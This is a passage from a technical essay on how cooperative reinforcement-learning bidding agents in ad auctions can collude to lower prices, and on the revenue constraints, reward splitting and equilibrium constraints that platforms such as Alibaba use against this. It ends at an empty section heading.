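The strict condition is stronger than necessary for a seller that cares only about revenue. Suppose a platform offers an impression for $6, first to C, who values it at $7, and then, if C declines, to A, who values it at $10. The pair gains $1 if C accepts and $4 if C lies and declines, so this procedure fails the condition. But the platform gets $6 either way, and when C lies, the impression goes to the advertiser that values it more.

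Wu (2025), in *Posted Price and a Knockout Auction*, judges each auction by the lowest revenue that honest or collusive bidding could produce. If the colluders maximise their joint surplus, posting a price is optimal by this measure. Agents that share a reward net of payments are colluders of this kind.

Other economists have found ways for the seller to earn more than a posted price by exploiting disagreements within the ring. Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, showed that the seller need not lose anything to collusion under three main assumptions: bidders care only about their average profit, each has private information about its own value, and they can collude only after committing to take part. The seller in effect charges the group a fixed sum for the right to decide who gets the item, so the group cannot gain at the seller's expense. When the values are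 correlated, the method generally also needs more than two bidders.

*Auction design in the presence of collusion* (Pavlov, 2008) compares three auctions for two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the bidders compete, all three auctions earn an average of 5/12, or about 0.417, the highest average any auction can earn in this case.

- **Second-price auction with a floor of 1/2.** A ring pays only the floor price, and it buys in the three cases out of four where at least one value is above 1/2. Revenue falls to 0.375.
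- **Entry fees, following Che and Kim.** Each bidder pays 5/24 in advance, and after that the bidders pay only each other. Once they have joined, the seller has its 5/12 and nothing they agree on can reduce it. But if they compare values before joining, they will stay away when both values are below 5/12. Revenue then falls to 0.344, which is less than in the second-price auction with a ring.
- **Pavlov's auction.** There is no entry fee. A bidder that bids alone gets the item for 5/9. If both bid, the higher bidder gets the item and pays its bid to the other, who pays 5/9 to the seller. Revenue stays at 5/12 even if the bidders can agree beforehand on whether to take part.

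Pavlov's auction withstands a ring because the members disagree about the best plan. When they compete, they buy whenever the higher value is above 1/2. They would do better as a group if they bought only when it is above 5/9. But a member with a high value would expect a lower payoff from that plan than from competing, so it would refuse to join. Pavlov's general results assume one item, values drawn independently from the same distribution, and a ring that includes every bidder.

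Che and Kim (2009), in *Optimal collusion-proof auctions*, also let bidders coordinate on whether to take part. The seller can still earn as much as they would without collusion if at least one bidder stays out of the ring, if there are several rings, or if the best auction would sometimes leave the item unsold. If the seller can't earn that much, according to the 2007 working paper of the same title, the seller sometimes refuses to sell to the ring's members in the best collusion-proof auction.

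These designs work only if members would leave the ring rather than accept a bad deal. An agent with a shared reward has no reason to reject a plan that raises the total. In Pavlov's auction, two agents rewarded for their joint profit would learn to bid only when their own values exceeded 5/9. The seller would be paid in 69% of auctions and earn 0.384 on average, about 8% less than 5/12. The auction would in effect become a posted price, and even the best posted price would earn only 0.385 from these agents.

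The loss is this small because the seller in the example knows how the values are distributed. An ad platform has to estimate that distribution, and if it relies on past bids from cooperating agents, it will set the price too low.

Entry fees would work better with software agents than with human rings in one respect. Advertisers sign up for automatic bidding before their agents place any bids, which is the order of events that Che and Kim assumed in 2006. Low bids by the agents would then not affect the fee. But to set the fee, the platform would need to know what the impressions would have earned in competition, and that price is unknown.

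### When few outside bidders are left

Without a new auction design, the main protection against collusion comes from advertisers that the shared policy does not control. This protection weakens slowly as the first advertisers come under the policy, then very quickly as the last ones do. Suppose ten advertisers with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 compete in a second-price auction. Advertisers outside the policy bid their values, and the policy enters a bid only for its highest-value member.

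| Advertisers in the shared system | Average revenue | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | – |
| 5 | 0.788 | 4% |
| 7 | 0.723 | 12% |
| 8 | 0.648 | 21% |
| 9 | 0.491 | 40% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% |

A platform that tried the system on half its advertisers would hardly notice a loss and could conclude that it was safe to include the rest. The average share of advertisers in the system can also be misleading. Revenue falls by 4% if half the advertisers in every auction belong to it, but by 50% if all the advertisers in half the auctions belong and none in the other half do.

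Outside bidders may also lower their bids. In the example with the agency, advertiser 2 is independent, but it reduces its bid from $3.15 to $2.90. In the second position, it gets 10 clicks and pays advertiser 3's bid for each. When that bid is $2.30, advertiser 2 makes a profit of $17, and it would make more from the 20 clicks in the top position only if they were priced below $3.15 each. When advertiser 3's bid falls to $1.80, advertiser 2's profit in the second position rises to $22, and the top position is more profitable only below $2.90 a click. This response causes half of the platform's $10 loss. In a VCG auction, independent advertisers have no reason to lower their bids.

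According to Decarolis and colleagues, an agency also does more damage when its clients are next to each other in the ranking, other things being equal. Clients will be adjacent more often as more advertisers join a shared system. Competition between agencies may not solve the problem. It reduces the loss in some cases, but in others the auction may have no stable set of bids, and the agencies could go through the cycles of rising and falling bids seen in early first-price search auctions.

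The choice of reward also affects how well outside bidders keep prices up. Guan and colleagues used a global objective that included the sales of advertisers who set their own bids, so that the agents would not crowd them out. This also makes a low bid less risky for the agents. If A loses its $10 impression to an outside bidder who values it at $3, a reward that counts only the agents' winnings falls by $10, while one that counts everyone's winnings falls by only $7.

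### Who loses from low bids

Low bids transfer money from the platform to advertisers, and whether this does harm depends on whose interests count. In the agency example, the platform loses $10. Advertiser 1, a client of the agency, and advertiser 2, which has no connection to it, each save $5. The other advertisers pay the same as before. All the ads keep their positions, so users see the same page.

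Consumers may even benefit from collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) simulates two merchants that sell competing products on a site like Amazon. Each merchant uses Q-learning, with its own profit as the reward, to choose a product price and a bid for the sponsored position at the top of the search results. Some consumers look only at the first results because searching further takes time and effort.

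When merchants compete with full information, high search costs make the sponsored position more valuable, so merchants bid more for it and pass the cost on to consumers. Zhao and Berman's algorithms learned to coordinate, as pricing algorithms had in earlier research, but they could coordinate on ad bids as well as prices. When search costs were high, merchants gained more from cheaper advertising than they would have from higher product prices. Product prices ended up below the competitive level, and sales rose.

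Zhao and Berman then looked for this pattern on Amazon, using daily data on about 2 million products in the results for more than 2,000 search terms. Product prices were lower where high search costs coincided with heavy use of pricing algorithms. This correlation fits the model but can't establish that lower ad bids caused the lower prices. They also had to infer the use of algorithms from how merchants' prices moved together.

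In Zhao and Berman's model, the platform can also gain because it takes a commission on every sale, but how likely this is depends on how much of its income comes from advertising. Suppose merchants sell 100 items at $20, with a 15% commission and advertising costs of $2 per item. The platform earns $300 in commission and $200 from ads. If the merchants stop paying for ads and cut the price to $18, the platform earns only $2.70 per item and must sell about 185 items to make the same $500. Zhao and Berman found that the increase in sales could make up for the lost advertising income when search costs were high, and that a higher commission could recover some of that income. Raising the minimum ad bid did not help, because the algorithms responded by bidding even less.

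This result doesn't apply directly to agents that only place bids. In the simulation, the algorithm that saved on advertising also set the product price. Alibaba's cooperative agents left prices to the merchants, so consumers would benefit only if merchants noticed that their advertising costs had fallen and lowered their prices. A platform without commissions would have no such compensation for its lost revenue, and in display advertising the websites that carry the ads would bear some of the loss.

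Advertisers don't all benefit either. Decarolis and colleagues describe an agency with three clients in a VCG auction that could raise its clients' total profit from 650 to 655 by moving one of them down a position. That client would then earn 145, but it could earn 150 by leaving the agency and bidding for itself, so the agency doesn't move it. Agents trained only on total profit would make the move, because their reward doesn't account for an advertiser's option to leave. The advertiser might never find out that its software had given up the better position to help someone else.

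Advertisers may also object when a platform tries to protect its revenue. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* reports that when exchanges used floor prices in second-price auctions, advertisers complained that the floors were opaque, and there were concerns that sellers were manipulating them. A platform that trains its customers' agents to keep prices up invites the same suspicion, because the extra revenue comes from the budgets those agents are supposed to spend well.

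## Requiring a minimum revenue during training

When the shared reward is the same at high and low prices, the platform can add a separate constraint that sets a minimum for total payments. Training then maximizes the reward among the policies that meet this minimum. In the two-auction example, the agents reached the highest total value, $20, whenever they all bid the same share of value, below two thirds. Revenue was $12 times that share. If the platform requires at least $7, only shares between about 58% and 67% remain. The agents still reach $20, and the platform earns between $7 and $8, whereas without the constraint it could earn anything from $0 to $8.

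The constraint applies to low revenue whatever its cause, so enforcing it doesn't require proof of collusion. It does require choosing a suitable minimum. A minimum of $1 would still allow bids at a tenth of value, and no policy could meet a minimum of $9, because the budgets in the example limit revenue to $8.

### Limits and penalties

A platform can also pay the agents for revenue inside the reward, which is easier to program but works differently. Take A and B again, with values of $10 and $8, and suppose the reward is their joint profit and the platform wants a price of $6. Under a hard limit, the agents choose exactly $6, because any higher price costs them profit. If the platform instead adds w times the price p to the reward, the reward becomes

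10 − p + wp = 10 − (1 − w)p.

With w = 0.9, the best price for the agents is still zero. With w = 1.1, they push the price as high as they can. With w = 1, every price is equally good for them, so no weight makes them prefer $6 to every other price.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this argument about deep learning in general. A fixed weight sets how much the requirement counts relative to the objective, so it only indirectly determines the level that training reaches. They give a small curved problem in which every weight below 1 ignores the requirement and every weight above 1 satisfies it by far more than necessary, which makes the objective much worse. In practice, people find a usable weight by trial and error, which took seven training runs in one example where a network had to do without half its parameters. They also argue that lowering a weight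 can look like routine tuning, whereas lowering a stated minimum from $6 to $5 clearly relaxes the requirement.

Their preferred alternative lets the weight change during training. For a revenue limit, the update would be

new λ = max(0, λ + s × (required revenue − actual revenue)),

where λ is the weight on revenue and s is a step size. The weight grows while revenue is too low and shrinks once revenue is above the limit. The method isn't automatic, since in the curved problem it needed extra damping to settle. Ramirez and colleagues also concede that a model can meet a limit on its training data and miss it on new data, which is a serious concern for ad auctions, where demand changes daily.

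Some penalties set a minimum revenue and charge the agents only when revenue falls below it. Since A and B together gain a dollar for each dollar off the price, a charge of $1.10 for each dollar below $6 would hold the price at $6, but a charge of 90 cents would not. Alibaba's 2021 system used a penalty of this type, so its effect depends on the size of the charge.

### The constraints in the 2021 system

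Guan and colleagues began with a formal problem for a whole day of search auctions on Taobao. Each ad has its own objective, which is expected clicks, expected additions to shopping carts or expected sales. There is also a global objective, the expected sales of all ads, including those of outside bidders. The bids must satisfy these conditions:

- No ad in the system spends more than its budget.
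- Its spending divided by its expected clicks stays below the advertiser's cap on cost per click.
- It achieves at least a guaranteed minimum on its own objective, which the platform estimates from past logs and which should be no lower than what the advertiser would get by bidding for itself.
- The total payments of all ads are at least η times their total sales.
- Each auction has at most one winner.

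Only the condition with η puts a lower limit on payments. Low bids make the spending limits easier to meet, and an ad can reach its guaranteed minimum at any price.

Guan and colleagues set the minimum as a fraction of sales because they considered a fixed sum ambiguous and risky. With η at 5%, revenue must be at least 50,000 yuan on a day with 1,000,000 yuan of sales, and at least 30,000 yuan on a quiet day with 600,000 yuan of sales. The rule is the reverse of a return-on-spend constraint, since it caps the average return on advertising at 1/η, here 20 yuan of sales per yuan spent. It therefore conflicts with advertisers' targets if those average more than 20. When revenue is at the minimum, agents that sell 10% more must also pay 10% more.

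The system computes each bid as a weighted average of two other bids. The first serves the ad's own objective. The second uses the same formula for every ad, multiplying expected sales per click by the average past ratio of advertising cost to sales among the ads in the auction. Small neural networks choose the weights and adjust each of the two bids by at most 30% up or down. This limit itself protects against collusion on very low bids, because agents that start from ordinary bids can't learn to bid a hundredth of those amounts, at least not in one round of training.

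### The score that replaced the constraints

Training did not enforce the formal conditions directly. Guan and colleagues simulated each candidate policy on logged auctions and scored it against a benchmark policy, Optimized Cost Per Click (OCPC), the bidding software that Alibaba was already using. If S and R are total sales and total revenue under the candidate, and S₀ and R₀ are the same totals under the benchmark, the global score is

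S/S₀ − 1 − |R/R₀ − 1|.

A policy that raises sales by 10% but cuts revenue by 40% scores 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30, while one that raises sales by 5% and leaves revenue unchanged scores +0.05. Revenue above the benchmark also lowers the score, because advertisers would not welcome higher sales at a higher cost.

η has disappeared from this formula. Suppose the platform had set η at the benchmark's own ratio of revenue to sales. A policy with 10% more sales and unchanged revenue would break the formal rule, yet it scores +0.10. The score also allows revenue to be traded away. Below the benchmark, each percentage point of revenue counts the same as a point of sales, so a policy with 45% more sales and 40% less revenue scores +0.05, as much as the policy that left revenue alone.

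The advertisers have separate scores, one for each group of ads with the same objective. For ads that aim at sales, the score is the group's sales relative to the benchmark minus its payments relative to the benchmark. The score for shopping-cart ads has the same form, and the score for click ads subtracts the relative cost per click. The guaranteed minimum for each ad is gone, since a group's score can rise while some of its members lose. Training then maximises

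global score + 1.2 × the lowest of the three advertiser scores.

This sum rewards low prices. Suppose the same ads win the same auctions as under the benchmark and only the payments change, by the same proportion everywhere:

| Payments compared with the benchmark | Global score | Each advertiser score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.22 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
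| 10% lower | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| 30% lower | −0.30 | +0.30 | +0.06 |

When revenue is at or below the benchmark, a further fall of x lowers the global score by x and raises every advertiser score by x. Because the advertiser score has a weight of 1.2, the combined score changes by −x + 1.2x, a gain of 0.2x. Any weight below 1 would make this a loss. The revenue term in the global score is therefore too weak on its own to do what Guan and colleagues introduced it to do.

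The training procedure guards against collusion that lowers payments. It uses an evolutionary method that tests 10,000 random versions of the networks in each round, keeps up to 2,000 of the best and varies them for the next round. From the second round on, it first discards every candidate whose global score or lowest advertiser score is worse than the best result of the previous round. A candidate that only cuts payments below the benchmark has a worse global score, so the procedure discards it before applying the combined score, which could otherwise favor it.

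The first round has no earlier scores for comparison, so candidates are ranked by the combined score alone. Suppose one candidate pays 20% less than the benchmark for the same impressions and scores −0.20 + 1.2 × 0.20 = +0.04. Another keeps revenue steady and scores +0.01 globally and +0.02 for advertisers, or +0.034 combined. The cheaper policy ranks higher. If its scores become the standard for the next round, the discarding rule prevents prices from falling further, but it also prevents a simple return to the old prices, because that would lower the advertiser scores. The rule also protects the global score rather than revenue itself, so below the benchmark, a candidate with 5% more sales and 5% less revenue than its predecessor keeps the same global score and passes.

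### Results and the missing test

Guan and colleagues trained on one day of Taobao auctions and tested on the next. Each day had a billion auctions and nearly a million ads. The table shows results for the test on 9 August 2020. Guan and colleagues list the benchmark as 100%, but their formulas give it a score of zero, so the table shows each result's difference from 100.

| Bidding method | Global score | Click ads | Sales ads | Shopping-cart ads |
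|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual bids for each keyword | −13.3 | −12.4 | −11.9 | −12.6 |
| 2018 search-ad system | +4.5 | −5.5 | +4.3 | −1.3 |
| 2018 display-ad system | +6.7 | −3.4 | +6.4 | −0.6 |
| 2021 system | +11.6 | +6.2 | +7.2 | +12.9 |
| 2021 system, own-objective bids only | +5.3 | +4.9 | +6.4 | +7.8 |
| 2021 system, common bid only | +12.4 | +1.3 | +9.9 | +3.2 |

The 2021 system beat the older methods on every score, and a second pair of days in July gave similar results. But the figures do little to support the warning about collusion. Both 2018 systems had positive global scores, so any revenue they lost was smaller than their gain in sales. Very low prices would also have raised the score of the click ads, but that score fell. The 2018 systems' failure to exclude low prices therefore did not ruin revenue in this test. The test doesn't show that the 2018 designs were safe, because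 Guan and colleagues had adapted both systems by giving them one agent for each group of ads, and the auctions still contained outside bidders.

The last two rows come from experiments that removed parts of the system. Guan and colleagues also replaced the network that sets the weights with a single fixed weight, which made little difference. No experiment removed the revenue term, so we can't tell whether that term, the discarding rule, the 30% range or the outside bidders kept prices up, or whether prices would have fallen at all. The obvious test is to train the same networks with a global score of S/S₀ − 1 and compare the platform's income.

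Guan and colleagues also did not report revenue separately from sales, so a global score of +11.6 could mean 11.6% more sales at unchanged revenue, or 20% more sales and 8.4% less revenue.

The live test ran for 15 days in September 2020, with 20% of Taobao's search traffic on the new system and another 20% on the benchmark. The new system retrained each day on the previous day's records. Its global score averaged +4.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.75%, so sales rose by at least 4.42% on average, and this gain outweighed any loss of revenue. This is good evidence against a collapse in prices over two weeks, but the test could have missed a moderate fall. If the ads shared budgets across both parts of the traffic, money the agents saved in one part could also have raised bids in the other.

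The live scores were about five points lower than the offline ones. Guan and colleagues suggested that this was because the simulator relied on predicted purchases and because the logs of later auctions left out ads that had run out of money. Because of these omissions, an agent that saved money in the simulator still could not bid in auctions that its ad had originally missed.

### What a limit on the total can miss

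A minimum on total revenue doesn't control how much each group of advertisers pays. Suppose a platform earns $100 a day from phone ads and $100 from shoe ads. If the agents lower payments for shoe ads to $50 and raise payments for phone ads to $150, the total is still $200, but phone advertisers are paying for the shoe advertisers' savings. A separate minimum for each category would prevent this, but each benchmark would be based on fewer auctions and so would be less reliable.

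The agents can also raise revenue by making outside bidders pay more. In a second-price auction, an agent that expects to lose can bid just below the outside bidder, so that the outside bidder pays nearly its full bid. Guan and colleagues noted that the platform can control the second-highest bid through its own agents, and they considered this an advantage because it makes the revenue constraint easier to meet.

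The agents' score gives them a reason to use this power. Suppose that, of $100 in benchmark revenue, the system's advertisers pay $60 and outside bidders pay $40. The agents then cut their own advertisers' payments to $45 and push outside bidders' payments up to $55. If the same ads win, the global score stays at zero, because it counts outside bidders' sales but not their costs. Each advertiser score can rise by 0.25, so the combined score rises by 0.30, and the discarding rule does not apply because total revenue is still $100. The agents would need to predict outside bids well, since a bid that is slightly too high wins an unwanted impression. Guan and colleagues did not report outside bidders' payments separately, so it is unknown whether anything like this happened.

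The limit is harder to meet this way when there are fewer outside bidders, and impossible when there are none. Yang and colleagues describe them as a small minority on platforms such as Kuaishou. If they paid $10 of the $100 instead of $40, their payments would have to rise by 150% to make up the same $15.

A minimum on advertising revenue can be too strict for a platform with other income. In the market that Zhao and Berman studied, the platform earned commission on extra sales when ad bids were low, so a minimum on its combined income from ads and commission would suit it better.

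### When the benchmark drifts

The benchmark in the 2021 system came from logs of auctions in which OCPC had placed the bids. This works as long as OCPC keeps running. Once the new agents have replaced it, new logs contain the prices those agents produced, so any earlier shortfall lowers the benchmark computed from them. If revenue ends each month 5% below the current benchmark and that result becomes the next benchmark, revenue after a year is 54% of what it was, although it was never more than 5% below the benchmark for that month.

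The common bid has a similar feedback loop, because it depends on the past ratio of advertising cost to sales. The networks can lower this bid by at most 30% in each round. But if the platform recalculates the ratio only from the resulting payments, a second round can lower the bid to 49% of its original level and a third to 34%. A ratio averaged over a long history would fall more slowly. This decline is only a possibility, and the 15-day test could not have revealed it, because OCPC was still bidding on the traffic used for comparison.

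Economists know this problem from auctions in which the seller learns from bids. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2020) describes companies that bid in the same seller's auctions billions of times a day. If they bid below their values, the seller underestimates what buyers are willing to pay and designs later auctions in ways that favor the bidders. A self-interested bidder might bid low deliberately for this reason. Agents trained on a single day's shared reward do not bid low to influence later auctions, but their low bids distort the data in the same way.

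A fixed benchmark avoids this feedback. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2020), in *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, show when a seller can keep such a standard fixed. If the seller knows the distribution of bidders' values, and that distribution meets standard conditions, the best reserve price is constant. Learning from past bids helps only when the distribution is uncertain. Ad platforms usually face this uncertainty because demand differs between weekdays, weekends and shopping festivals, so a revenue figure from last spring soon becomes useless.

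As a compromise based on the design of the 15-day test, a platform could permanently run the old policy on a small random share of traffic and compare revenue per impression. This benchmark would follow demand but would not be computed from the new agents' prices. Advertisers would forgo the new system's gains on that share. The two parts of the traffic would also need separate budgets, or savings in one would still affect prices in the other.

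### Newer constraints

The formal problem in PlatformBid includes a limit for each measure the platform cares about. For example, Yang and colleagues require total revenue to be at least as high as under a baseline bidding strategy. The 2021 score had a similar purpose but allowed a tradeoff between revenue and sales. In their simulations, however, Yang and colleagues used a floor price instead of enforcing the revenue requirement.

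They reported revenue separately for their live test on Kuaishou. Over 13 days, with each method running on its own isolated third of the traffic, their method BidFlow raised platform revenue by 0.30% compared with the existing bidding software, a tuned Decision Transformer. Yang and colleagues suspected this kind of method of holding prices down in their simulations. If it was also doing so on Kuaishou, its revenue was easy to match.

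*Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints* (Mou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), also from Alibaba, constrains how each agent spends its budget, which supports revenue without a benchmark. It maximises the total value won by all advertisers, but only over sets of bids in which no agent could win more for its own advertiser within its budget. Because this constraint uses individual winnings, it rules out most of the low-price outcomes that are stable under a shared reward, including the one in the two-auction example where everyone bids 1% of value.

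In Mou and colleagues' model, each agent multiplies its values by a single factor. An agent satisfies the constraint if it spends its whole budget or if its factor has reached a fixed maximum. They conclude that the platform's revenue equals the sum of the budgets and that optimising revenue separately is redundant. This holds only if every agent spends its whole budget before its factor reaches the maximum and training finds an equilibrium.

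In their experiments it often did not. They simulated 1,000 agents and 70,000 impressions and enforced the constraint partly through a penalty, whose weight they varied:

| Method | Total value | Revenue | Share of runs within 5% of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight 10 | 5,572 | 4,670 | 66% |
| Penalty weight 50 | 4,980 | 5,291 | 77% |
| Penalty weight 100 | 4,693 | 5,478 | 80% |
| Agents optimised separately | 4,723 | 5,130 | – |
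| System of Wen and colleagues | 4,880 | 4,855 | – |

With a weight of 50, the method beat the other two on both value and revenue. With a weight of 10, it achieved the most value, but revenue was 9% lower than with agents optimised separately. Changing the weight alone changed revenue by 17%, so a platform using this method would still have to monitor revenue.

*Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) proves a revenue guarantee for first-price auctions in which each agent bids a fixed share of its values, up to 100%. The model treats the impressions for each keyword as a good that the platform can divide among advertisers. Its "no unnecessary pacing" rule requires any agent that ends with money left to have bid its full values. Agents that all bid 1% of their values and keep most of their budgets break this rule.

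Suppose the platform sold the two impressions from the earlier example in this way. B bids its full $8 for the first one, and A bids 80% of its values, or $8 for each. A and B tie for the first impression, which the equilibrium gives to B, and A wins the second. Each agent spends its whole $8, so revenue is $16, twice the most the platform could earn in the second-price version. But the agents win a total value of $18, which is $2 less than the best possible allocation would give them.

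Caragiannis and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium earns at least half of the highest revenue that the advertisers' values and budgets allow, even compared with a seller that could charge each buyer a different price. If campaigns start and end on different days and the platform recalculates the equilibrium daily, the guarantee falls to a quarter. Neither figure depends on past prices, so suppressed bids can't lower the required revenue. But the guarantee assumes the platform knows each day's supply and can calculate the equilibrium. An agent that saves money for an expected busy evening would break the rule without colluding if the evening turned out to be quiet.

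## Putting individual incentives back into the reward

A revenue constraint leaves the shared reward unchanged and limits which policies agents can learn. A platform can also change the incentives so that an agent gains by bidding more. Returning to fully individual rewards would bring back the original problem, in which well-funded agents buy impressions that others value more. As a compromise, Wen and colleagues divided the shared reward according to the agents' bids. Mou and colleagues kept total value as the goal but required each agent's policy to be nearly the best one for its own advertiser.

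### Dividing the reward by bid

In the system of Wen and colleagues, agent i receives the total value won by all agents, multiplied by a share

αᵢ = exp(bᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(bⱼ/τ),

where bᵢ is the agent's bid, the sum runs over all agents, and τ is a setting called the temperature. The shares always add up to 1. If two agents bid 3 and 2, the higher bidder gets 98% of the reward at τ = 0.25 and 56% at τ = 4. As τ approaches zero, the winner takes everything, as with individual rewards. As τ grows without limit, the shares become equal, and the agents have the same incentives as under a fully shared reward.

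Suppose an impression is worth 10 to A and 8 to B, bids can range from 0 to 5, and A bids 3. B's reward then depends on its bid and the temperature as follows:

| B's bid | τ near 0 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 4 | τ very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (loses) | 0 | 0.18 | 4.38 | 5 |
| 2.75 (loses) | 0 | 2.69 | 4.84 | 5 |
| 3.25 (wins) | 8 | 5.85 | 4.12 | 4 |
| 5 (wins) | 8 | 8.00 | 4.98 | 4 |

At a low temperature, B gains a lot by outbidding A, and A has the same reason to outbid B in return. At τ = 4, B loses by bidding slightly more than A but gains by bidding slightly less or much more.

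In the second row, B raises its bid from 2 to 2.75, which raises the price that A pays without changing the winner. The split rewards B for coming close to winning, while neither an individual reward nor a shared reward gives B anything for the higher bid. The higher bid also costs B nothing, because A pays the price.

The 2018 search-ad system of Zhao and colleagues added each agent's own reward to the shared one, which also gave close rivals a reason to compete. How close they had to be depends on the weights of the two rewards, which the original description does not specify, as Rawat notes. But once an agent does better by losing, every losing bid earns it the same amount, so the combined reward gives it no reason to raise its bid.

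Dividing the reward among agents according to their bids lets a single agent gain by raising its bid, which makes low prices harder to sustain. It does not penalize the agents as a group for low prices, however. If they all cut their bids in the same proportion, the total reward stays the same and the shares only become more equal.

This incentive weakens as the number of agents grows. If each of the nearly 400 ads competing for an impression in the Alibaba log had its own agent and the temperature τ were 4, an ad that bid 5 against 399 bids of zero would receive less than 1% of the value it had won. Wen and colleagues avoided this by grouping the ads under three agents, but a platform with more agents would need a lower temperature.

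### What the two-agent theorem proves

Wen and colleagues also tried to calculate the temperature at which agents switch from competing to cooperating. Their theorem covers one auction with two agents, whose values are v₁ and v₂, with v₁ the higher. It states that the agents cooperate if v₁ is at least twice v₂, or if

τ ≥ log(2v₂/v₁ − 1) / (b_min − b_max),

where b_min and b_max are the lowest and highest permitted bids. Otherwise they compete. For values of 10 and 8 and bids from 0 to 5, the threshold is log(0.6) / (−5), or about 0.10.

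"Cooperative" here means only that the agent with the higher value bids at least as much as the other. Bids of 0.10 and 0.08 are cooperative, and so are bids of 5 and 4.99. A platform therefore can't use the theorem to predict whether prices will be high or low.

The formula also contains an error. The proof compares the most B can receive in two situations. If A bids at least as much as B, B does best by tying, which earns it half of 10. (The proof gives A the impression when bids are equal.) If B bids more, it does best when it bids 5 and A bids 0, which earns it 8 / (1 + exp(−5/τ)). B prefers the tie if

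5 ≥ 8 / (1 + exp(−5/τ)),

which means that exp(−5/τ) must be at least 0.6 and τ at least 9.8. The published fraction is upside down. At τ = 0.10, B would receive almost 8 for outbidding A and only 5 for tying, so it would not prefer the tie. The units point to the same mistake. The shares depend on bids divided by τ, so a bid range ten times as wide needs a threshold ten times as high, but the published formula makes it ten times lower. Wen and colleagues used temperatures of 2 and 4 in their experiments, where the two versions of the formula give opposite answers for this pair of values.

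Even with the fraction corrected, the proof has another problem. It maximizes B's reward over both bids, but B controls only its own. Above 9.8, this does not affect the conclusion, because B can tie whatever A bids and receive 5, and no higher bid earns it more. Below 9.8, the proof shows only that B would outbid A if A bid low enough.

A has no reason to bid that low. A higher bid increases A's share and can only increase the total, because the impression is worth more to A than to B. So A's best bid is 5 at any finite temperature. B can't bid more than 5, so it also bids 5 if A wins ties, or possibly just under 5 if chance decides them. In this auction, best responses therefore lead to a price at or near the maximum whatever the temperature, with no switch from cooperation to competition.

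The temperature still determines how strong an incentive B has to bid higher. When A bids 5, raising B's bid from 0 to 5 increases B's reward from 0.76 to 5 at τ = 2 and from 2.23 to 5 at τ = 4, but only from 4.88 to 5 at τ = 100. A learning algorithm could easily miss the gain at τ = 100. The theorem also leaves out budgets, which are the main reason for an agent to bid less than the maximum when its reward ignores payments. With budgets, a weak incentive to bid higher may not outweigh the value of saving money for later auctions.

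### The temperature experiment

Wen and colleagues tested the split on their replay of Alibaba's search auctions, using three agents with unequal budgets. They trained each version for 2 million steps and averaged three runs:

| Reward | Revenue | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Individual (τ = 0) | 79.3 | 99.6 |
| Split with τ = 2 | 74.8 | 101.2 |
| Fully shared (τ = ∞) | 57.5 | 101.9 |

The split with τ = 2 recovered about four fifths of the revenue that the fully shared reward had lost, and kept about two thirds of the gain in welfare. Welfare was highest at τ = 4, where it reached 103.1. But the fully shared reward had raised welfare by only 2.3 points, no more than the standard deviation in the main test with equal budgets, so three runs can't establish which temperature is best for welfare. The difference in revenue is more convincing because it is larger.

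With the split alone, revenue still varied a great deal when budgets were larger. In a test with doubled budgets, revenue averaged 99.6, with a standard deviation of 18.2. The full system therefore combined the split with bar agents, which learn minimum bids during training.

### Requiring bids that suit each advertiser

The temperature has no natural meaning for an advertiser, who cares how much better it could do with other software. Mou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Nash Equilibrium Constrained Auto-bidding With Bi-level Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of their work on equilibrium constraints, limit that amount directly. Let Gᵢ be the value that agent i expects to win over the day, and Gᵢ* the most it could win by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. The platform solves

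maximise Σ Gᵢ, subject to Gᵢ ≥ Gᵢ* − ε for every agent i.

Policies that meet this condition form an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. Mou and colleagues argue that software bidding for an advertiser should put that advertiser's interests first, partly for ethical reasons and partly because dissatisfied advertisers may leave. If several equilibria exist, the platform may choose the one with the highest total value or the one with the highest revenue.

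In the two-auction example, B won nothing when everyone bid 1% of value. B could have bid $1 for each impression and won both for 10 cents each, and they are worth $12 to it in total. If ε is $2, the 1% policy breaks B's limit by $10.

Training gives each agent a weight λᵢ equal to the amount by which it breaks the limit, or zero if it doesn't. The next update counts the agent's own winnings 1 + λᵢ times, so B's count 11 times and A's once. The update is also meant to reduce what B could win by switching, which it can do by raising A's bids until B can no longer afford to take the impressions from A.

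Finding Gᵢ* requires solving a separate bidding problem for every agent, which would be impractical with thousands of them. Mou and colleagues instead train one policy to find the best response for any agent, given its budget and other features. They justify this by proving that the agents' problems differ only in their starting conditions if the auction applies the same rules to all bidders. In a test with ten agents, each agent using the common policy won between 86% and 98% of what it won with a policy trained for it alone. The algorithm can therefore underestimate how much an agent would gain by switching. One agent won 822 with the common policy and 953 with its own, so if it were already winning 800, the algorithm would estimate its gain at 22 instead of 153.

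They also prove that a penalty can replace the search for best responses inside each update and give nearly the same solutions. One condition of the proof is that an agent whose policy falls short of its best response can always improve it by a small change. Auctions can easily violate it. If the price is 5, an agent that bids 1 gains nothing by bidding 2, even if bidding 6 would gain it a lot.

The later version, *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints*, avoids this search through its rule that agents must spend their whole budget or reach the highest permitted multiplier. If x is an agent's unspent budget and y is the distance between its multiplier and the maximum, the requirement is essentially

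x + y − √(x² + y²) = 0.

This holds when one of the two is zero and the other is not negative. With x = 3 and y = 4, the left side is 2, which measures how far the agent is from meeting the requirement. Mou and colleagues prove that the calculation converges under certain conditions. One is that an agent's spending responds to its own multiplier at least as strongly as to all the other agents' multipliers combined. In a second-price auction with bids of $10 and $8, the winner's spending doesn't change when it bids slightly more, but rises dollar for dollar with the other agent's bid.

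### Results with tighter and looser limits

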